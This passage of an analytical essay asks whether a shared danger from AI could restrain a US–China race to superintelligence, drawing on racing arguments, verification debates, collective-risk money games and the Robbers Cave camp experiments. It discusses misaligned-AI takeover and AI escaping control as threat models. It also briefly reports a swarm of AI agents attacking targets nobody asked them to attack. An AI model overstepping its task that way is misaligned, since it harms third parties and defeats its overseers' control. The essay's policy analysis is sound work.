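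Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes it harder to stop. A lot of safety research consists of testing AI for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a bad result is of little use if competition prevents anyone from acting on it. Racing also leaves less time for research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

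Their broader objection is that alignment would remove only one of five possible catastrophes, the takeover by a misaligned AI. The other four could happen with AI that does exactly what its makers intend:

- Someone uses it to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting it.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control of their institutions.

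Suppose that, in the example, these four dangers add 10 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, so that a state estimates the risk at 12% if it wins and 30% if its rival does. Against a rival that holds back, racing is now better than holding back only if C is below about 4, instead of 25, which makes joint restraint far more attractive. But against a rival that races, racing is still better by 0.5 + 0.09C, as before, because the added risk is the same whoever wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic.

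Supporters of racing could also argue that the added dangers depend on who wins, since a dictatorship may be more likely to abuse an obedient AI. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence that gave America a decisive advantage over other countries would give whoever controlled it the same advantage within America. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could use it to overpower the institutions that are supposed to make America the safer owner. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants strict limits on what democracies do with AI, though he would still arm them with it.

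### Whether someone will build it anyway

In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued that the entente strategy was "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views. He later described a camp within AI safety that wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically start from the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own group should build it.

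The defensive argument for racing depends on the claim that a race is inevitable. A state that expects to race alone has no defensive reason to do so, and the growing term in 0.5 + 0.09C applies only if the rival is racing. Transformer gives several reasons to doubt that China is. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Chinese government has not gathered computing power into one place, as a serious state project would probably require. China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. This is decent evidence about Chinese policy so far. But Aschenbrenner's case always rested on the expectation that China would "wake up" later, and the evidence is weaker on what China would do once it saw an American project nearing success.

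American racing may push China to race too. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that, in general, a state that races will persuade its rival that racing is necessary.

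Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument's premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, so it makes no difference who is more careful. If the risk of catastrophe is 90% whichever state wins, and the prize counts only when the AI turns out safe, the winner can expect a tenth of the prize. That is less than the half each state gets when both hold back, so neither would race against a rival that held back, even if it thought catastrophe no worse than defeat. Racing against a rival that also races would still bring a small gain, so each state would rather stop under a deal than stop alone.

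Amodei thinks pessimists of this kind mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He thinks AI systems are too messy for anyone to predict from first principles that they will seek power. That is a fair objection to near-certainty of doom, but it also counts against confidence in a 2% estimate.

### Cheating and verification

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments understood AI well enough to take the danger seriously, they would also understand that military and economic dominance was at stake. Of the racers' arguments, this one challenges the common-enemy hypothesis most directly, because it implies that governments would become more tempted to race as they came to fear AI.

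He also thinks cheating would be too easy and too rewarding. After the nuclear cuts that began in the 1980s, each superpower still had thousands of warheads, so neither could have disarmed the other by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could let a cheat dominate its rivals. In January 2026, Amodei likewise saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He made a partial exception for biological weapons, where he thought the common threat of terrorism gave some chance of global restraint because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

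Katzke and Futerman answer that in a trust dilemma, verification only has to make compliance likely enough. In the payoffs they use as an illustration, an 11% chance that the other side will cooperate is enough. But in another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It builds, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one, and it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. Imperfect verification may therefore be enough for a state that fears its own AI, but a state this confident of controlling it would need something close to proof.

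It is uncertain how reliably inspectors could verify limits on AI development. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. They concede that spreading training over many sites would make verification harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, propose a halt led by the United States and China, with limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research. Their plan relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other.

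Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal too, but only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. The plan is weakest before then, when China would have the strongest reason to sabotage or attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner himself calls the early incentives for a first strike "tremendous".

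By 2026 the two camps had moved somewhat closer. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic as open to a pause if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants Washington to use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the same set of proposals also calls for extending the American lead. Both aims can be sensible, but China may suspect that an agreement on those terms would keep it permanently behind the US.

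### The belief that restraint needs

A shared danger can restrain both states only if each believes that its own AI would be dangerous too, and not much less so than its rival's. A state can believe this without thinking alignment is impossible. A government could expect scientists to solve alignment in twenty years and still want a joint halt if it thought nobody would solve it in the time a race allows.

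Where an accident happens could therefore matter as much as its size. In the example, an accident in the rival's laboratory that raises its risk from 20% to 30% increases the advantage of racing when the rival races to 0.5 + 0.14C. If the accident instead happens at home and raises the risk there from 2% to 12%, that advantage shrinks to 0.5 + 0.04C, and racing when the rival holds stops being worthwhile at about C = 4. Frightening news about Chinese AI could thus speed America up, while equally frightening news about American AI might slow it down.

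Amodei's change of mind fits this, at least loosely. In January 2026 he said that much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In June he called the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable", mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. By September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, he wanted slower progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). 观察者网 reports that he still made this conditional on keeping the American lead. Failures at home seem to have changed his view of how fast AI should progress more than his view that America should lead.

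Critics of racing should worry less if alignment methods kept working as AI systems grew far more capable, researchers could predict failures before tests revealed them, and a leading developer gave up months of its lead when a test went badly. Good behaviour by today's systems would persuade few of them, because they expect current methods to work up to a point and then fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there can be no decisive evidence either way until sufficiently capable systems exist. Until then, governments must choose between racing and restraint without knowing whose estimate of the risk is right.

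## Money games in which a group can lose everything

Researchers have had people play games for real money to test how they respond to a shared danger. In a collective-risk game, players will probably lose their money unless the group pays enough to prevent it. The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and four colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They had climate negotiations in mind, as did most researchers who later adapted the game.

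Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, they paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without knowing who the others were. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability that the experimenters had announced at the start. An equal share of the target was €20 each. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities:

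| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

When the chance of losing everything was 10%, prevention cost more than the expected loss, so the groups had no reason to pay. At 50%, the two were equal. Players clearly gained by cooperating only at 90%, and even then half the groups failed, mostly by a small margin. A greater danger did make people cooperate more, as the common-enemy hypothesis predicts, but it had to be very large compared with the cost of avoiding it.

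When the risk of losing everything is 90%, the game is close to an assurance game, except that a player can pay slightly less than an equal share and hope the others make up the shortfall.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, examined what happens when players don't know how much is enough. They put 500 students in groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. In one version the threshold was 150. In the other four, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had paid.

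Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone contributes 15 chips. A player who keeps one €1 chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 return, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. Nobody gains by cheating, so this is an assurance game.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the group is about to contribute 200 to be safe. A player who keeps one chip back saves €0.95 but raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. Contributing the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, but every player has the same reason to keep one, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

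In theory, cooperation should break down once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95. The students' behaviour changed almost exactly there:

| Threshold in chips | Average cost to a player of one missing chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
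| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was 7%.

Nobody knows at what capability an AI would escape control, so AI resembles the versions of the game with an unknown threshold, in which every group failed. A government may think that its next model is very unlikely to escape control. But if two rival governments think this about every model, they will eventually build one that does.

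In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment with 400 students, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survived when players didn't know the size of the loss but collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. Players who know the threshold know that one missing chip will trigger the loss. A loss of somewhere between €10 and €20 deters them about as well as a loss of exactly €15, since even €10 is far more than a player can save by cheating. So governments wouldn't need to agree on whether uncontrolled AI would kill millions or everyone, as long as even the milder outcome was much worse than holding back.

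But the size of the loss matters. The formula implies that with a threshold between 100 and 200, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. So a government that considered an AI catastrophe bad enough could have reason to hold back if its rival did too, even if it knew very little about where the threshold was. This is the most hopeful reading of these experiments, but it rests on the theory, because none of the groups faced a loss that large.

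### Warnings halfway through

Later experiments mostly confirm that groups do worse when the threshold is unknown. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2015), every group that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty generally reduced success. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Nine of 10 groups raised $120 when that was the target, but only 3 of 10 did when the target could be anything from $0 to $240.

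Some groups also received a surprise warning after five rounds. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 7 of 10 groups raised $120. When it narrowed the range only to $84 to $156, 4 of 10 did. With so few groups, even the improvement from three groups to seven could be due to chance.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes a later game with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups were told at first that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. They immediately paid much more, but only 28% of those given a vague warning and 36% of those given a precise one reached 150. Among groups told from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached it. Starting late seems to have cancelled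 out the benefit of knowing more about the threshold.

When groups knew throughout only that the threshold was between 50 and 150, 80% of them raised 100 tokens, as did all the groups that knew it was 100. So uncertainty does not always destroy cooperation, especially when safety is fairly cheap. But with the uncertain threshold, a group that stopped at 100 still had about an even chance of catastrophe.

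An AI accident would probably resemble the vague warning, because it could convince both governments that the danger was real and close without showing how much further they could safely go. A precise warning would require a scientific understanding of when people would lose control of AI, and it would have to come while both sides could still change course.

### Inequality, pledges and representatives

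In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students play Milinski's game with a 50% risk of loss. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, which left the first three poorer. Players in half the groups could also make non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

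Without pledges, 5 of 10 equal groups succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 unequal groups. With pledges, the figures were 7 of 10 and 6 of 10. The samples are small, but the results suggest that inequality hurts groups mostly when their members can't communicate.

In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players paid more from the start. They gave €3.17 on average in their first free round, against €2.06 in groups that failed. Among poor players, 90% thought that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of rich players agreed. If states behave similarly, the country ahead in AI may have to make the first visible sacrifice, which would make it difficult to seek restraint from China while also extending America's lead.

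Barrett and Dannenberg's players could make pledges too, but pledges did little for them once the threshold was very uncertain. The difference is probably that pledges help people who already want to cooperate if others will, but don't remove a reason to cheat. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* similarly found that communication helped even culturally mixed groups but had no effect on committed free riders. Talks between the United States and China are therefore worth most if both governments already prefer joint restraint to winning.

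Governments also decide on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who paid for all three. The risk of loss was 90%. In the first game, 5 of these 15 groups succeeded, compared with 9 of 15 groups of six people playing for themselves. The experimenters had picked the first representatives at random, so acting for others seems in itself to have made people less generous. Voters then tended to keep the representatives who had paid least.

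By the third game, fair representatives were covering all of the selfish ones' shortfall in 10 of 15 groups. States may not be able to do this with AI. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, no amount of American restraint can make up for a Chinese project that continues, or the reverse. This helps cooperation because neither side can hope to leave the sacrifice to the other, but it also means that one reckless government can ruin everyone's efforts.

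### A race with a prize

These players could gain nothing by defecting except the money they held back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a rival and a prize. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in the lead at the end won 100 units, while no single round paid more than 2.4. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's risk of suffering a setback and losing everything if they won. For a player who always chose unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

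Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and 90%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and there is weaker evidence that they also chose it more often when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last two analyses in advance, so both findings need a new test.

People may have kept taking the risk partly because one unsafe choice could be enough to win. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who made none would take the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% version. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, which should deter a selfish player more than a shared catastrophe that a rival can cause anyway. It is therefore discouraging that people kept taking the risk, but the game involved only private danger and cannot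 show how the same people would treat a shared one.

### From players to states

Several features of the collective-risk games made cooperation easier than it would be between states. In the ten-round games, players saw exactly what everyone had paid, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to inspect or guess. The experimenters announced the odds, so nobody could believe that only other people's choices were dangerous. Groups could also practise, and across the three kinds of group that Milinski and colleagues compared, their success rate rose from 40% in the first game to 67% in the third. States might learn from small AI accidents, but they would get no second try after losing control of a superintelligence.

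The players also cooperated by giving money, whereas AI restraint means giving up something profitable. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies, 67 of which used threshold games, and cites tentative evidence that groups find it harder to reach a target when players can take money out as well as put it in.

In other ways, states are better placed to cooperate than these players were. Only two countries lead in AI, and smaller groups may find it easier to cooperate. In the first game of the 2016 experiment, groups of six succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 33% for groups of 18 individuals. Governments can also agree on inspections and penalties, which the players could not. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, which enforces cooperation through trade restrictions.

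Because the stakes were small, the games could understate or overstate how much restraint governments would show. A student might gamble €20 for fun, while a government that feared extinction might be far more careful. But a government would also lose far more than €20 by giving up a chance to dominate AI, and what mattered in the games was the size of the danger relative to the cost of avoiding it. Living through a real shared danger may not change behavior much. A 2024 study by Vriens and colleagues, listed in FORRT's replication database entry *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, compared play before and after Covid-19 and found that contributions and the chance of success stayed about the same.

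Perhaps the most important difference is that the players were strangers with no reason to want each other to lose, whereas a state may count its rival's gain as its own loss and distrust any pledge the rival makes. Experiments on groups that already dislike each other can test whether a shared danger softens that kind of hostility. The most famous of these took place at a boys' summer camp.

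## Robbers Cave and later experiments on shared goals

In the summer of 1954, a team led by the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, turned them into two hostile groups, and then tried to reconcile them. It was the last of three such camps. As Bazar recounts in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the psychologists had set out after the Second World War to solve global conflict. Sherif deliberately left a common enemy out of the 1954 camp and instead tested superordinate goals, which the groups could reach only by working together.

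### How the boys became enemies

The boys were about 11 years old, white, Protestant and middle-class, and lived with both parents. According to The Pickup, researchers found them by visiting two dozen Oklahoma City schools, watching fifth-graders at recess and reading their records. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues explain in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961) that they wanted boys so similar and so well adjusted that nobody could blame later hostility on religion, poverty or an unhappy childhood. The boys did not know each other. Their parents paid a nominal fee of $25 or less, which allowed the researchers to ask them not to visit.

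The boys arrived in two groups of 11, and the staff kept the groups apart for about a week. Each group had to pitch tents, cook from bulk ingredients and do other jobs that no boy could manage alone. Sherif and colleagues report that each group soon had a leader, a name and its own customs. The Rattlers, for example, prided themselves on being tough and swore a lot. Two homesick boys left the other group, the Eagles. When the staff told each group about the other, both immediately wanted to challenge their rivals, though they had never met.

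The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other contests, with a medal and a four-bladed knife for every boy in the winning group. On the first day, the winners gave three cheers for the losers. That evening, after losing the tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin at night, and the Eagles raided back with sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case of another attack. After four days of contests, the staff had to drag the boys apart, and neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

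The adults had contributed to the hostility, as Sherif and colleagues acknowledge. They kept the scores close by adjusting the points for events that only they judged, such as cabin inspection. They fixed the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles, the smaller group, would win, because a defeat might have broken the group up. They also timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find their burnt flag before the Eagles reached the field. But burning the flag was the boys' own idea. They had nothing else to fight about, and had become enemies by competing for a prize that only one side could win.

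### Contact, thirst and a stalled truck

The researchers first tested whether the groups would get on better if they spent time together. They arranged seven meetings over two days, including shared meals, two short films and firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and kept the adults out of the way so that the boys could mix. The groups sat apart, shouted insults and threw mashed potatoes. One Rattler dropped his pencil because the brand was "Eagle". Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact alone did not reduce the hostility and mostly gave the boys new occasions to express it.

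The staff then introduced shared goals. They shut a valve on the camp's water tank, rolled boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told both groups that the water had failed and that finding the fault would take about 25 people. Search parties, each from a single group, walked along different stretches of the supply and met at the tank, thirsty. For more than half an hour, boys from both groups took turns trying to clear the tap, sharing knives and advice, until adults finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers still had a little water in their canteens, so they let the Eagles drink first.

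The water shortage may have given the boys a common enemy as well as a shared goal, so it was not a pure test of a shared goal. Before the water ran out, the staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that nobody would blame the camp. But the staff also suggested a leak or a faulty pump, and Sherif and colleagues describe no talk of vandals at the tank. By supper, the goodwill had faded and the boys were throwing food at each other again.

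The next task was to pay for a film, *Treasure Island*, which the staff said would cost $15. One Rattler proposed that the Eagles pay all of it. An Eagle proposed that the Rattlers pay $10, the camp $5 and the Eagles nothing. They settled on $3.50 from each group, which came to 39 cents for each of the nine Eagles and 31 cents for each of the 11 Rattlers. Both groups accepted this as fair because each group paid the same amount, although each Eagle paid more than each Rattler.

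Two days later, the staff took everyone to a lake 60 miles away. A driver who was supposed to fetch lunch pretended his truck would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to it and pulled. The groups mostly took separate ends of the rope on the first attempt but mixed on the second. The Eagles had just decided to cook separately, but the meat for the main dish came uncut in an eight-pound can. While the boys were still arguing, the two groups began making lunch together. The staff had also mixed up the tent parts, so neither group could put up its tent without trading with the other.

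On the last evening, the groups entertained each other around a campfire, with no task to bring them together. Most of the boys wanted to go home on one bus, and on the way the Rattlers bought malted milks for everybody with $5 they had won in a contest.

The researchers measured the boys' attitudes after the tournament and again at the end of the camp:

| Measure | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, at end | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, at end |
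|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen friends who were in the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Share of disliked boys who were in the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Share of ratings of the other group that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

(The last friendship figure may be slightly wrong. The report counts 15 choices of Rattlers out of 56 by the Eagles, which would be 26.8%.)

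These are large changes, although most of the boys' friends were still in their own group. The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one pair of groups and no comparison camp where the staff ended the tournament and waited. Hostility might have faded anyway once there was no prize to fight over. Two days of contact had failed to reduce it, which counts against that explanation, but two days is not long. The staff members who collected the friendship choices also knew what Sherif expected to find.

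### The outside team of 1949

Sherif had tried uniting rival groups against a common enemy at his first camp, in 1949. Sherif and colleagues describe how the staff let 24 boys make friends, split the friends between two groups and then had the groups compete until they were calling each other names and fighting. After the experiment, the staff tried to repair the damage by arranging a softball game between a team drawn from both groups and boys from a neighbouring town.

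Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the game against a common opponent worked. This is real but limited support for the common-enemy hypothesis. The game was a quick attempt to repair relations after the experiment, not a planned test, and the 1961 book's summary of the camp gives no figures for its effect. The summary also mentions that the boys resisted the staff's efforts to break up the groups and mix them.

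Sherif nevertheless rejected the common enemy as a remedy, arguing that uniting some groups against others leads to larger and more destructive conflicts in the long run. This objection would apply if the United States and China joined forces against a third country. It is much weaker if the enemy is an AI that has escaped control, because no other group of people has to lose.

A common enemy does not automatically create a superordinate goal, which Sherif's definition requires to be one that neither group can achieve alone. Two groups can fear the same outsider while each hopes that the other will do the fighting, or believes that it can win by itself. A government that expects to solve alignment before its rival sees a danger but has no superordinate goal, and the case for racing that Aschenbrenner and Amodei made in 2024 rests on such an expectation. Stopping every dangerous AI project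 in the world fits Sherif's definition better.

### Camps that went differently

Sherif's second camp, in 1953, never reached the reconciliation stage. Sherif and colleagues say only that they had to end the study because the boys came to blame the camp's administration for the friction. Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, gives a fuller account in *The Lost Boys* (2018), drawing on Sherif's archives. The staff had secretly damaged the boys' belongings, hoping each group would blame the other. But the boys had made friends before the staff divided them, and they came to suspect the adults.

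In an interview with The Art of Manliness, Perry says that Sherif and his assistants then set out to get a different result at Robbers Cave by goading the boys into greater conflict. Much of this is consistent with Sherif's own report, in which he admits to the fixed scores and the timed breakfast. Perry's criticism weakens the claim that competition naturally turns ordinary boys into enemies more than it weakens the claim about shared goals. But the staff wanted the groups to fight in the second week and make peace in the third, and the boys may have noticed what the adults hoped for both times.

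The 1953 camp may be the more interesting one for the common-enemy hypothesis. The staff were a real adversary doing real harm, and the two groups did not turn on each other. But the boys already had friends in the other group, so it is unclear whether the shared adversary or the friendships kept the peace.

Prior friendship seems to limit hostility between competing groups. Tyerman and Spencer (1983), in *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, watched English scouts who knew each other well compete in their patrols at an annual camp. They found nothing like the hostility at Robbers Cave in 1954, where the boys began as strangers. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, describes two former Rattlers who had first met at Robbers Cave. The United States and China fall somewhere in between, because many of their scientists and businesspeople know each other, but their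 security services presumably have no such friendships.

In Lebanon, the psychologist Lutfy Diab repeated the experiment with 18 boys from Beirut, split into two groups of five Christians and four Muslims each. Fighting broke out between the groups, which were only a few days old, rather than along the centuries-old division between the religions. This supports Sherif's view that competition can create hostility without any older grievance. But the fighting became so serious that Diab stopped the camp before trying to reconcile the boys, so the experiment offers no evidence that shared goals would have worked.

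### When joint work fails

The joint tasks at Robbers Cave all succeeded, and they were very unlikely to fail because the staff had staged the problems. The staff had blocked the tap and could unblock it, and the truck was never broken. Worchel, Andreoli and Folger (1977), in *Intergroup Cooperation and Intergroup Attraction*, examined what happens when joint work fails. They had pairs of groups compete, cooperate or work independently, then gave each pair joint tasks and told them that their combined effort had succeeded or failed.

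When groups succeeded at joint work, they grew to like each other more, whether or not they had competed before. When the work failed, groups that had not competed still grew to like each other more, but groups that had competed liked each other less. A likely reason is that former rivals can easily blame each other for the failure.

This is the most worrying result in this research for anyone who wants cooperation on AI to begin with an ambitious project. The United States and China are already competing. If they jointly monitored dangerous AI and still missed an accident, each might conclude that the other had hidden something, and relations could end up worse than if they had never tried. Starting with tasks that are likely to succeed, such as agreeing on definitions or testing a communication line, would be safer, but easy tasks require little restraint.

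More recent field experiments have studied people with stronger reasons to distrust each other than the boys at Robbers Cave had. In *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) studied Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, assigning them at random to football teams that were either all Christian or included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to eat at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes toward Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

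Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams. Having teammates from other castes increased friendships across caste lines, while playing against other castes tended to reduce contact with them. Sherif's basic finding that cooperation improves relations between groups and competition does not therefore holds up fairly well outside the camp. In the Iraqi study, though, the goodwill mostly did not extend beyond the kind of people and activities that had produced it. American and Chinese researchers who worked together on alignment might come to trust each other without changing the views of their countries' defence officials.

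It is also hard to know how long such effects usually last. In *Prejudice Reduction* (2021), Paluck, Porat and colleagues reviewed research from 2007 to 2019 and found that 76% of the studies tested brief, undemanding interventions whose long-term effects were unclear. They also saw signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results, which would make these methods look more effective than they are.

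### One group or two

Psychologists disagree about why shared goals work. Sherif argued that people dislike those who stand in their way and come to like those whose help they need. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed the common ingroup identity model, in which joint work helps because members of two groups begin to think of themselves as one larger group, and people generally favour members of their own group. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, interprets Robbers Cave this way, saying that the boys may have seen themselves as members of one camp when they pulled the truck, and as Oklahomans when they sang "Oklahoma" on the bus home.

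Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990) tested this in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?* They formed three-person groups and brought them together in pairs. Some pairs met under conditions that made them feel like a single group of six, while others kept their separate identities. Some pairs cooperated during the meeting and some did not. Among those who had kept separate identities, cooperation made people more likely to see all six as one group and reduced their bias in favour of their original three. This is what the model predicts, but the groups had existed for less than an afternoon, so members had little reason to feel attached to them.

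In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied humanities students and maths and science students at one university. Bias between the two groups was greatest when the researchers stressed only that everyone belonged to the same university, and weaker when they also acknowledged the separate groups, probably because people defend a distinct identity when they feel that someone is trying to dissolve it. Gaertner and Dovidio came to accept that people can hold a subgroup identity and a shared one at once, as players can be loyal to both a club and a national team.

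The boys at Robbers Cave also kept their own group identity alongside the shared one. After the two groups spent a day singing together, their truck dropped the Eagles at their cabin. The Rattlers shouted "Goodbye, Eagles", and the Eagles shouted back. For AI, this suggests that appeals to a single humanity could backfire if they seem to ask Americans or Chinese to set their country aside. It would probably be better to describe restraint as something two sovereign countries do together, each for its own people.

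### From camps to governments

Sherif himself applied the camp results to the nuclear arms race. In the 1960s, in *Creative Alternatives To A Deadly Showdown*, he called human survival the most inclusive superordinate goal and proposed a universal declaration in its favour, along with joint space projects and international universities. He left it to readers to judge whether small groups of boys could tell them anything about powerful nations. He also pointed out that thirsty boys can see for themselves that no water is coming out of a tap, whereas the public learned of the danger of nuclear war through experts who disagreed about how many millions would die. He thought that this debate hid the shared goal. The difference applies at least as much to AI, since experts disagree even about whether there is a danger of extinction. An experiment in which a threat appears without any joint task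 might be closer to the present situation than the water tank experiment was.

Followers also limit what leaders can do. In one of the camps, a high-ranking boy decided on his own to make peace with the other group. That group drove him off with green apples they had stored in case of attack, and his own group scolded him. Sherif concluded that a leader can only go as far as followers will accept, and that a shared goal gives the leader more room. At Robbers Cave, by contrast, the Eagles' leader resisted cooperation. Mason had risen to the top during the tournament and kept pressing for the Eagles to do things separately, and the others followed him less and less. A politician who has built a career on beating China, or on standing up to America, may have as little to gain from reconciliation as Mason did.

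The biggest difference between the boys and rival states is that the boys had adults in charge. The staff stopped the fights when they became dangerous, ended the tournament, chose the joint tasks and made them unavoidable. Sherif and colleagues acknowledge that the boys always knew the staff were "the ultimate authority in setting bounds". The psychologist Michael Billig went further and argued that the staff were a third group, and the most powerful one in the camp. No one has this kind of power over the United States and China. Each can decide that a joint task isn't necessary, and neither can count on anyone to step in.

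The boys also needed several joint successes to reconcile. They were throwing food a few hours after they had fixed the water supply, and some later still objected to camping together. The friendly campfire came only after days of joint work that produced a new result every few hours. Governments might need years to complete as many joint projects, and an election or a spying scandal could interrupt them.

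Finally, the boys had nothing to win by defecting. The staff had already awarded the knives and the trophy when the water failed, and neither group could gain an advantage by leaving the truck where it was. States are still competing over AI. Sherif never tested the closer comparison, in which the groups would have had to repair the water supply during the tug-of-war, and the first group to walk away from the tank would probably have won the trophy.

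## Experiments on whether threat softens or hardens hostility

The boys at Robbers Cave had to unblock a water tank together. People who hear that AI could escape human control usually have no such task and learn only that they are in danger. Psychologists have tested how a threat alone affects people's feelings about other groups. Some found more hostility and others found less, partly because they studied different kinds of threat.

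### Danger from a rival and danger to everyone

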